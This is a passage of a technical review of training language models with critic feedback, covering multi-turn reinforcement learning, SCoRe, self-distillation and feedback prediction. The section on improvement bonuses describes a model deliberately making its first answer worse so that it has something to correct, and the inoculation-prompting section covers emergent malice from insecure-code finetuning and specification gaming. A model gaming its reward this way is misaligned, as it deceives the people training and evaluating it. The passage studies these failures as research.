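The result was reversed on Binary Matrix, in which the model must give each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Multi-turn training raised the success rate of first attempts to 95%, while single-turn training reached only 12.5%. The paper's discussion of the results does not explain this. Single attempts may have succeeded too rarely for the model to learn from them. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, and a second attempt guided by a critique gives the model another chance to find one. Once the model has learned the counting rule, the rule works just as well without a critic. The task also has no equivalent of "infeasible", a fixed answer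 that is often right. But the paper gives one score per method with no spread across repeated runs, so the single-turn run may just have been slow to start improving.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each critique with one sentence stating whether the model's answer was correct. Under multi-turn GRPO, first attempts at Knights and Knaves were about equally good with either kind of feedback. Their explanation is that, without distillation, neither kind can do much to change the first response. That is too strong as a general claim, because on MATH500 the full critiques led to better first attempts than the single sentence did, even under plain multi-turn GRPO. Some of what the critiques contained, or of what the model learned by using them, did carry over to first attempts on MATH500.

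*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against a general rule. Its method uses a critic only when every unaided attempt at a problem has failed, a case in which the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. The critic summarizes what went wrong, and the model tries again with the summary inserted into its reasoning. If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares the new attempts, keeping the feedback in the prompt. After training on 4,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% accuracy across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO and 30.2% before training.

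The comparison with ordinary GRPO implies that the models took these tests without feedback. If they did, training that rewards answers written with feedback produced a large gain in unaided performance. But shared weights may not explain the whole gain, because parts of the method train first attempts directly. When the unaided attempts at a problem include both successes and failures, the model trains on them with ordinary GRPO. When every answer in a group fails and every answer written after feedback succeeds, the method uses a different loss. This loss raises the probability of the successful answers given the feedback and lowers the probability of the failed answers given the prompt that produced them. If the first round of feedback was enough, that prompt contained only the task. Li and colleagues therefore show that first attempts can improve when training prompts include feedback,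 but their main comparison does not separate the possible causes of the improvement.

### When the second attempt has no new information

Kumar and colleagues encountered nearly the opposite problem in 2024, when they trained models to correct themselves without a critic. They gave the models the same request to look for errors whether the first attempt was right or wrong.

In an early experiment, they ran ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning but updated the model only on its second attempts, dropping the first term of the gradient above and keeping the second. They expected second attempts to improve more than first attempts, but both improved and the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time.

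First attempts improved even though no part of the update acted on them, which is good evidence that shared weights can carry an improvement from one prompt to the other. The likely reason is that the second prompt contained only the task, the model's own answer and a stock sentence, so it added nothing the model could not have produced itself. Any reasoning that led to a correct second attempt could also have led to a correct first one.

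According to Kumar and colleagues, the collapse happens because a model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its answer between attempts or by learning to give its best answer at once and repeat it. When a well-informed critic comments on the first attempt, a model that repeats its answer forgoes points it could have earned by reading the critique. The same objective that made the two attempts similar in self-correction can therefore let them differ when feedback is present.

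Supervised finetuning did not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on transcripts in which it had corrected a wrong answer. After training, its second attempts on MATH were correct 41.2% of the time, compared with 41.4% before. Finetuning on wrong answers paired with correct ones taught the model to repair a fixed set of old mistakes, but as training continued, it got worse at repairing its new mistakes.

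Their solution, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards only for second attempts, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the untrained model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of first attempts. Here the researchers hold first attempts still on purpose, so that the model learns to give a different answer the second time. In the second stage they reward both attempts and add a bonus of α(r₁ − r₀) for improvement, with α = 10. Leaving out parts of the method had these effects on MATH:

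| Training | First attempts correct | Second attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with the bonus | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |

First attempts score the same with and without the bonus, so in this experiment it did not damage them.

### When a bonus for improvement favours a wrong start

The bonus gave no reason to start with a wrong answer because Kumar and colleagues credited it only to the second attempt. Had they credited the first attempt with the whole total, as Song and colleagues' algorithm does when γ = 1, the scores would have been very different. The arithmetic below is not from their paper:

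| First attempt | Second attempt | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

If correct answers always survive revision, a wrong first attempt has a higher expected total than a correct one when its chance of being repaired exceeds 2 in 11, or about 18%. After training with SCoRe, the model repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH and made about 2% of its correct ones wrong. At those rates, a correct first attempt would average 1.74 and a wrong one 1.60, so the incentives would be nearly balanced. Such a bonus becomes more dangerous as the critic improves, because more wrong answers get repaired. At the 73% repair rate from Shortest Path, a wrong first attempt would average about 8 and a correct one at most 2.

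Discounting reduces the danger that a wrong first attempt earns more reward than a correct one. If the model is certain to be right on the second attempt, this happens only when γα is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried one combination that passed later rewards back to the first attempt, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. Here γα was 0.8, so a correct first attempt still earned more, and the model again learned to leave its answers unchanged.

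A model rewarded for corrections can make its first answer worse so that it has something to correct. Abbasloo and Cheng, whose model argues against its own answer and then answers again, write that they have observed this exploit in their code. In the runs they report, first-answer accuracy did not fall. They treat this as a required check and base no claim on it, because first answers also improved in the version that did not reward the argument.

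They also checked for copying, another risk when a critique contains the answer. In the version without a reward for the argument, 69% of the model's final answers repeated the opposing answer, compared with 39% to 42% in the versions that rewarded the model for ruling correctly on the argument. Rewarding a model's judgement of the criticism, as well as its final answer, may therefore discourage it from adopting whatever the criticism proposes.

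### Inoculation prompting

Research on a different problem gives separate evidence that text in a training prompt can limit what a model learns for prompts without that text. Finetuning often teaches unwanted habits along with wanted ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reduces the unwanted habits by asking for them in the training prompts, then leaving that instruction out when the model is in use.

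In the simplest experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these data learns both habits. The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and tested the model on other kinds of questions without the instruction. It almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half made the finetuned model answer in French.

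Finetuning on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. An instruction describing the model as writing code with subtle errors greatly reduced this effect, but a very similar instruction without any mention of errors did not reduce it. The benefit therefore comes from describing the behaviour, and not from simply adding a sentence to the prompt.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. This is plausible because, in supervised finetuning, the push on the model's score for a target token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. To take invented numbers, if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.1. A critique that lists the cells of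 a path may work in the same way. It makes the right moves probable before any training, so the model mostly has to learn how to follow the critique.

Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could fairly easily bring back inoculated habits. They suggest that the model may learn to show the habit only when something in the prompt triggers it. A model that depends on feedback behaves similarly, with the critique as the trigger. According to Tan and colleagues, concurrent work by Wichers and colleagues on small open models found that inoculation lets a model learn a capability without compromising its alignment.

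These experiments give only limited support in the case of feedback, because they concern behaviors the model could already produce on request. GPT-4.1 knew Spanish before finetuning, and the experiments tested whether it would use Spanish without being asked, whereas a model that cannot find a path through a grid has to learn a new skill. The inoculating instruction is also a general description that fits every example it precedes, while a critique addresses one answer. Tan and colleagues used only supervised finetuning in their experiments. They leave open whether the method works in reinforcement learning, although they cite a study by Azarbal and colleagues in which similar prompts reduced specification gaming, where a model exploits flaws in its reward.

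The experiments also show that a behaviour can persist without the training prompt when the prompt does not describe it. Models finetuned on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code without the instruction, though they were much less malicious elsewhere. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the instruction described the malice but not the coding habit. By analogy, a critique that only points towards an error should leave the model more to learn than one that supplies the answer, and more of that learning should carry over to first attempts. Song and colleagues' experiment with one-sentence verdicts did not support this, since the less informative feedback led to first attempts that were no better on Knights and Knaves and worse on MATH500. But a bare verdict also gives the model less help in finding a correct revision, so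 it has fewer successes to learn from. A fair test would compare critiques that lead to equally many successful revisions but reveal different amounts of the answer.

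## Training the unaided model on its own corrected answers

Multi-turn training makes a successful revision more probable when the prompt contains the task, the first attempt and the critique. Song and colleagues propose making the same revision more probable when the prompt contains only the task. This is a form of self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher does better only because its prompt includes feedback, and training moves the student's answers, produced without feedback, towards the teacher's.

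Researchers first applied this idea, called context distillation, to prompts that contained no critiques. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one that showed a helpful assistant at work. Snell and colleagues did something similar with instructions in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). A critique, unlike these prompts, applies to only one answer, so training on the corrected answer helps the unaided model with other tasks only if the correction contains something those tasks share.

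### From a revision to an update

In the earlier notation, the single-turn objective J₁ averages rewards over answers to the task x₀, but a revision y₁ is an answer to the longer prompt x₁, which includes the critique. An importance weight corrects for the difference:

- w = π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁)

For one task, the average weighted reward of the revisions is:

- Σ π(y₁ | x₁) · w · R(x₀, y₁) = Σ π(y₁ | x₀) R(x₀, y₁) = J₁

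The probability of the revision given the critique cancels out, which leaves the single-turn objective. The average of w · R · ∇log π(y₁ | x₀) is therefore the single-turn gradient, even though every sample comes from a model with feedback in its prompt. This holds as long as the model with feedback could give any answer that it might give without feedback.

Suppose that a correct answer has a probability of 0.4 with the critique in the prompt and 0.01 without it. Each sample of that answer then gets a weight of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. The model samples the answer 40% of the time, so after weighting, the answer influences the update as much on average as if the model had to find it without the critique. The critique makes the answer appear more often in training, but it does not change the average direction of learning.

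The trouble is that the weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If each token in a 100-token revision is 5% less probable without the critique, the revision's weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If each token is 5% more probable, the weight is about 131. A few revisions with very large weights can then dominate an update, and the estimate swings widely from one batch to the next. Song and colleagues tried the full weights and two ways of clipping them, which limits how far a weight can move from 1. Training was unstable with all of these, so they dropped the weights. With A for the reward after subtracting a baseline, the update becomes the average of:

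- A · ∇log π(y₁ | x₀)

In the invented example, the correct answer now has forty times as much influence. However, the update is biased because it no longer follows the single-turn gradient. It moves the student towards answers that earned a reward with the critique in the prompt, even when the student would not have reached them from the task alone. The derivation of imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) made a similar simplification by treating the proposal distribution as constant. Song and colleagues have better grounds for theirs, because they compared the alternatives and found that the variance did more harm than the bias.

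### A baseline that preserves the signal

The obvious baseline to subtract is GRPO's, which here would be the mean reward of the revisions in a group. But it fails when feedback works well, because a group gives no update if its revisions all succeed or all fail. With a success probability of p₁ and N revisions per group, the probability of this is:

- p₁ᴺ + (1 − p₁)ᴺ

For groups of eight revisions with a 95% success rate, this is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. At a 99% success rate, it is 92%. A reliable teacher therefore gives the student almost nothing to learn from, even if the student still fails all of these tasks on its first attempt.

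Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts from each revision's reward. If all eight first attempts fail and all eight revisions succeed, this baseline is 0, so every revision scores +1 and the student learns from all of them. As first attempts improve, the baseline rises and correct revisions score lower. Once every first attempt succeeds, a correct revision scores 0 and the student no longer learns from it.

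The choice of baseline also matters when only some revisions in a group succeed. Suppose all eight first attempts fail and seven of the eight revisions succeed, so the revisions' mean reward is 0.875. With that mean as the baseline, each correct revision scores +0.125 and the wrong one scores −0.875, so the strongest push on the model is away from the one wrong revision. With the first attempts' mean of 0 as the baseline, each correct revision scores +1 and the wrong one scores 0.

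With full importance weights, the two baselines would lead to nearly the same update on average. The average of w · ∇log π(y₁ | x₀) would be zero, because it is the gradient of a sum of probabilities that always equals 1. Subtracting a constant from the rewards would therefore change only the variance. Without the weights, this average is generally not zero, so the baseline also affects what the student learns. In Song and colleagues' tests on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, the baseline from first attempts gave clearly better results.

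They also compared their method with finetuning on correct revisions, which is close to ILF. In their notation, this means using the raw reward without a baseline, so a correct revision always counts for 1 and a wrong one for 0. The student therefore learns nothing from failed revisions and keeps imitating successful ones on problems it can already solve. Finetuning on correct revisions did worse on both tasks than self-distillation with either baseline. ILF also had a selection step, so this result is more a test of its training rule than of the complete method.

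### How much of the help carries over

Song and colleagues add the self-distillation update to multi-turn GRPO, so the most informative comparison is with multi-turn GRPO alone, on both first attempts and attempts made after feedback.

| Percentage correct | Multi-turn GRPO, first attempts | Multi-turn GRPO, after feedback | With self-distillation, first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
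| Shortest Path | 38.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.3 | 69.2 | 54.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 57.8 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 5.0 | 13.3 | 5.8 |

On Shortest Path, the self-distilled model solves as many puzzles on its first attempt as the other model solves after a critic has corrected it. On Knights and Knaves, it solves many more. These effects are large, and the training method is the only planned difference between the models. The earlier Shortest Path results raised the doubt that the model might always be answering "infeasible", but a model that did so could not score 83%, so self-distillation taught the model to find paths.

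The gains in mathematics are much smaller. On MATH500, self-distillation adds 2.5 points after training on DAPO and 2.0 points after training on DeepMath, while feedback at test time adds about 16 or 17. The model therefore loses most of the benefit of feedback when it answers without it. Song and colleagues note that the puzzles used for training and testing are of the same kind, whereas the mathematics problems differ more. A corrected path through one grid demonstrates a procedure that works in every grid, but a corrected sum in one competition problem may teach the model nothing about the next.

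Creative writing also improved. The score on LitBench rose from 6.41 with multi-turn GRPO to 8.80, and on WritingBench from 6.29 to 6.71. The model trained only on story writing, which is all that LitBench tests, while WritingBench includes other kinds of writing. As with the puzzles and mathematics, gains were larger on tasks that resemble the training tasks.

Self-distillation produced worse first attempts on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 when one-sentence verdicts replaced the critiques. Under plain multi-turn GRPO, the same change had done no harm on Knights and Knaves. On that puzzle, then, the content of the critiques seems to have improved first attempts only when the model also trained on its revisions without the critique in the prompt.

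### Scoring the first attempt token by token

Song and colleagues give one score to a whole revision. Several methods from 2026 skip the revision and use the teacher to score each token of the first attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It has four steps:

1. The student answers the task.
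2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's answer.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one example, the model must write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model assigns a much lower probability to the part of the code that includes n, while the probabilities of most other tokens hardly change. Comparing the probabilities with and without the feedback locates the error, even though the feedback contains no corrected code.

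Write f for the feedback and yₜ for the token at position t. The score of a token is:

- Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x₀, f, earlier tokens) − log π(yₜ | x₀, earlier tokens)

If feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A token that is equally probable with and without feedback scores zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so one wrong character in a program lowers the probability of every token in it. SDPO also compares the probabilities of tokens the student could have written at each position but did not. Its loss is the sum, over positions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's. Gradients pass only through the student, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

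On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The student receives only the question, so these scores measure single-turn performance. For science questions and tool use, where there was no written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher one of the student's successful answers to the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

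In another branch of methods, which began with work by Zhao and colleagues, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees a reference solution and scores the student's answer. Robert and Qader review this branch in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026). The general name for the method is on-policy self-distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues give the teacher a demonstration of the task instead, to teach a model new skills without erasing old ones. They found that self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary finetuning. Robert and Qader's explanation is that a model's own version of an answer is closer to what it already does, so the weights have to change less.

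The evidence is less clear on whether self-distillation causes more or less forgetting than reinforcement learning. According to Robert and Qader, one study that trained models on a sequence of tasks found more forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, while Hübotter and colleagues, who trained on a single task, found less. This difference in design may explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has settled the question.

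### What a better-informed teacher cannot pass on

A teacher may give good answers for reasons that the student has no access to. Write z for the information that only the teacher has, q_z for the teacher's distribution over the next token, p for the student's, and q̄ for the average of q_z over all the values that z might have, given what the student knows. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, proved that the average loss splits into two parts:

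- E[KL(q_z ‖ p)] = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + I

The last term, I, is the mutual information between z and the teacher's next token, which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about that token. The student can reduce the first term to zero by matching the average teacher, but it cannot reduce I. If the reference solution leads the teacher to put all its probability for the next token on "3" in half of all cases and on "7" in the other half, and nothing visible to the student distinguishes these cases, the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69.

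*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a perfect teacher produces no update to the student. An answer is a string of T bits, and it is correct if all the bits are the same. The student generates each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so on its own it would always generate a correct string. But when it scores the student's attempts, it predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time, regardless of the preceding bits. Averaged over attempts, its distribution is the same as the student's, so distillation leaves the student unchanged.

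This failure depends on the teacher scoring the student's attempts. If the teacher wrote its own answers, as it does in Song and colleagues' method, half of them would contain only zeros and half only ones. A student trained on those strings would learn to choose the first bit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds. What carries over to the student therefore depends both on what the teacher knows and on whether the student trains on complete corrected answers or on comments on its own attempts.

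### Copying from a better-informed teacher

Students often learn something harmful from an informed teacher. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, with a teacher that saw reference solutions. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the model referred more and more often to a solution that was not in its prompt. In one answer, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, wrote that this contradicted its own calculation, and started to recheck its work.

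Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise. Their average gradient points towards q̄, which is harmless, but each update points towards the teacher's distribution for one particular solution. Early in training, the direction the updates share is strong. Later, the student is close to q̄, and the remaining updates mostly push it to associate tasks with their individual solutions. This fits the rise and fall in accuracy, but it isn't needed to explain the invented reference. A teacher with a solution in its prompt will sometimes mention the solution, whatever it contains. The invented reference therefore has a fairly high probability under q̄ too, and a student that matched the average teacher perfectly would still write it.

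Their remedy uses the reward to decide whether to make an answer more or less probable, and the teacher only to decide which tokens' probabilities should change most. The resulting model averaged 4.69 points above the untrained one on five tests. *CEPO* (2026) also reports the underlying problem, with two forms of self-distillation scoring below the untrained model on four of five tests. The problem is not universal, though, as *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase during training in references to hidden information on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools.

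Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, separate the teacher's success from the student's more directly. They made teachers by giving Qwen3-4B extra information about 725 competition problems, and measured how many problems each kind of teacher could solve in at least one of eight attempts. They then trained a student with each kind and tested it on the thirty problems of AIME 2025.

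| Extra information | Teacher, training problems | Student, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

Each kind of help made the teacher much better but left the student worse than the baseline. With subproblems, the student solved about one fewer test problem than the baseline, which could be chance. With each of the other two kinds of help, it solved three fewer. The students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" although they had been given only the question.

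Du and colleagues then examined what the teacher was encouraging. The teacher had a graph of the solution's steps that was hidden from the student. Where the two strongly disagreed about a token, the researchers let the teacher continue for a few more words. Among continuations of up to sixteen tokens, 64 seemed to correct an error, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 referred openly to the graph. Disagreement between teacher and student is therefore a poor sign that the student has made a mistake. The probability the student assigns to the continuation is a better guide. When the student gave the tokens a typical probability below about 2%, some 91% of the continuations relied on hidden information.

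### Confident answers without the solution

The student can also copy a style of reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model used them 182.5 times per answer without help and 8.8 times with a full solution in its prompt, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. A model has little need to consider alternatives or check its work when it is given the solution, but it may need to do both when it isn't.

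To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues finetuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with solutions in its prompt, and another on 800 correct answers written without them.

| Training data | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79% | 92.19% |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.04% | 90.93% |
| Correct answers written with solutions | 20.21% | 65.52% |

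All the training answers were correct, so filtering for correctness does not prevent the drop in performance. The same problem could also affect any method that trains a student on successful revisions. But the two sets of answers also differed about sixfold in length, so the experiment cannot show whether the model got worse because it stopped expressing doubt or because it learned to stop early.

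*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports the first explanation. Four models all did worse on AIME24 after training on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and a version of the model that Kim and colleagues used fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) report evidence against that explanation in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*. When they removed or reduced the training pressure on such words, the students neither used them more nor became more accurate. The words may be a symptom of careful reasoning, in which case keeping them would not be enough to preserve it.

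The damage also depends on the task and the model. Kim and colleagues note that SDPO shortened answers in both chemistry and mathematics, but raised scores in chemistry and lowered them in mathematics. They think cautious reasoning matters most when test problems differ from the training problems. Robert and Qader report a study by Kaur and colleagues in which a teacher's extra information reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped models trained only to follow instructions. Song and colleagues used a model trained only to follow instructions, which may be one reason they did not see this failure.

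Self-distillation can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the share of problems it solves over repeated attempts. In another study that Robert and Qader describe, it raised the share of single attempts that succeeded from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student had become more reliable with the approaches it already used most often and had lost some rarer ones that also worked.

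Even when training improves the student, the extra information may contribute little. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that could reason at length before answering, while the student answered directly during training. The student gained 1.80 points on new problems when the teacher had no reference solution, 1.67 when the teacher's prompt included the answer to a different problem, and 3.10 when it included a polished solution to the right problem. The 1.30-point advantage of the polished solution over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The student was apparently learning mostly from the teacher's way of reasoning. When the student wrote long reasoning during training instead of direct answers, the same references led to lower scores.

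### Critiques in place of solutions

A critique follows the student's own answer, so it may make the teacher less likely to favor a completely different answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a larger model as the critic. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the incorrect ones, keeping close to the student's approach. They trained other students with reference solutions or with GRPO.

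| Training | Average accuracy over 12 samples |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% |

Kara and Ersoy examined the scores of individual tokens and found that a reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, even in a correct answer, because its wording and notation differed from the answer's. With the step-by-step critique, the probability of correct steps rose, and the sharpest drops came around the error. The critic had to copy out the correct steps, because when it wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher again lowered the probability of good tokens.

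The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test had only thirty problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same problems. Critiques also lose their advantage when the student's whole approach is wrong, because the critic then writes out a complete solution. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a web summary by the company where Kara and Ersoy did the work, adds that critiques take the most resources to produce of the three options. A reference solution can be reused across training runs, but every new answer needs its own critique.

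*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides broader evidence that locating the error matters. It compared 16 kinds of extra information on three tests of agents. Students tended to learn more when they disagreed with the teacher more at their mistakes than elsewhere. This predicted learning better than how much the information helped the teacher, which was an unreliable guide. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), however, students scored between 76.8% and 77.3% on AIME24 whether the teacher saw a full solution, a flawed one or only the final answer. Its method adds a reward to the comparison with the teacher, so a suitable training objective may make the choice of information matter less.

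*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) measures another weakness of scoring a first attempt. Its teacher is a separate, larger model, so this is not strict self-distillation. The researchers took the student's wrong answers to problems that the teacher could usually solve and asked the teacher to continue from various points. The teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time from the beginning, but only 29% of the time from near the end of the student's text, where 35% of its continuations arrived at the student's wrong answer. Yet when asked to list errors, the teacher remained fairly accurate, with 73% to 81% of its objections valid.

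The study's method, CriticOPD, therefore has the teacher criticize a wrong answer before scoring. The student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest with the critique and the correct final answer in its prompt. The teacher uses the same feedback when scoring the new text, and the student then trains on that text without the feedback. Across six mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 54.65%, compared with 50.08% after ordinary distillation from the same teacher. A 0.6-billion-parameter student improved by about four points.

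The researchers then changed the feedback, using the larger student and one training run for each version:

| Feedback | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and final answer | 0 |
| Critique only | −0.85 |
| Generic feedback | −1.46 |
| Final answer only | −5.90 |

Differences below about half a point could be chance. With generic feedback, the method kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over ordinary distillation, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on a second try. This agrees with the 2023 summarization study, in which rewriting without feedback produced most of the improvement in the revisions and the detailed critique added less.

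Giving the student only the final answer worked much worse than giving it generic feedback, and the student did worse than one trained by ordinary distillation. The researchers suggest that a student given the answer reaches it without correcting the derivation, and so learns to state answers instead of working them out. The final answer did no harm, and may have helped slightly, when the prompt also included the critique.

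## Training the model to predict the feedback

Self-distillation trains the unaided model on its corrected answers. In the other remedy that Song and colleagues propose, the model sees a task and its own answer, and learns to write what the critic wrote about that answer. The idea goes back at least to dialogue research from 2016, which called it forward prediction. Song and colleagues combine it with reinforcement learning.

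### The loss and its weight

Write π(c₀ | x₀, y₀) for the probability that the model produces the critique c₀ when a short instruction asks it to criticize the answer y₀ to the task x₀. With one round of feedback, the loss is:

- L = E[−log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀)]

Each token of the feedback adds to the loss, and tokens the model rated less probable add more. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The calculation treats the answer y₀ as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by writing answers whose feedback is easy to predict.

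Training then maximizes the two-turn objective minus the weighted loss:

- J₂ − λL

Song and colleagues set λ, the weight on the extra loss, to 0.2. Setting it to zero gives ordinary multi-turn training, so comparing their method with multi-turn GRPO shows what the extra loss contributes.

The loss is never computed on a prompt that contains only the task, so, as with training on revisions, it can improve first attempts only through the shared weights. However, the model has to work out the critique's contents to predict it, whereas it can copy from the critique when revising an answer. In the competition problem with the faulty last addition, the model could revise its answer by copying the correct sum, 56,841, but to predict the critique it had to add 54,872 and 1,969.

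### What the model needs to represent

Other critiques contain no corrected answer. In one version of Knights and Knaves, each of five people is either a sage, who always tells the truth, or a fool, who always lies. Avery says that Lucas is a sage. In its first attempt, the model concluded that Avery must be a sage "because he is correctly identifying Lucas as a sage", and later labelled two of the fools as sages. The critic called the reasoning about Avery circular and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions, but did not say who was a sage.

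To predict the word "circular", the model must detect that the answer assumes Lucas is honest without proving it. The critic also had to end with a verdict, and predicting that requires determining whether the whole answer is right. Solving the puzzle likewise requires distinguishing what is proved from what is assumed. If training sharpens that distinction in the model's internal representation of a half-written answer, the model may avoid the circular step next time, even though it never imitated a correct solution.

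The model can also lower the loss in less useful ways, such as learning the phrases the critic uses most or learning that most answers are wrong. Before training, only 5.8% of first attempts at this puzzle succeeded, so always predicting "incorrect" would have been right about 94% of the time.

### Why critiques might teach what rewards do not

Song and colleagues offer a theory of why critiques help early in training, when successes are rare. Let ε be the untrained model's success rate. If rewards are 0 or 1, failed attempts contribute nothing to the simplest estimate of the gradient. Suppose every success contributes the same amount z to one component of that estimate. The average contribution per attempt is then εz, and its typical size (the root mean square) is √ε · z, so the ratio of signal to noise is √ε. The number of attempts needed for a reliable estimate grows with the inverse square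 of that ratio, so it is on the order of 1/ε.

On the Binary Matrix puzzle, ε was 0.1%, so estimating one component would take on the order of 1,000 attempts, or about four of the study's training batches (32 tasks with eight attempts each). Over those four batches, the critic would comment on about 1,000 first attempts, and the model could learn something from every comment.

The theory also describes a problem that more attempts would not solve. Successful answers may barely push the weights in some directions, in which case training on rewards alone hardly moves the weights in those directions. Training the model to predict the feedback does move them, provided that the critiques vary enough to push the weights in all of these directions, a condition called the coverage assumption.

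The setting is idealized in other ways too. All attempts come from the untrained model, whereas in real training the model keeps writing new ones. The policy is log-linear, so the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of learned features, up to a constant. The estimate also omits the baseline that GRPO subtracts from rewards.

Song and colleagues prove that training the model to predict feedback changes its weights, but they state that they do not prove any improvement in reward. Part of the change in weights comes from random variation among critiques, so even critiques picked at random could satisfy the coverage assumption. The theory makes it plausible that critiques provide a signal where rewards provide none, but only experiments can show that the signal is useful.

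### First attempts after training

The experiments used the same model, critic and tasks as the tests of self-distillation. All of these scores are for first attempts:

| First attempts | Multi-turn GRPO | With self-distillation | With feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (%) | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (%) | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix (%) | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
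| MATH500, trained on DAPO (%) | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath (%) | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO (%) | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
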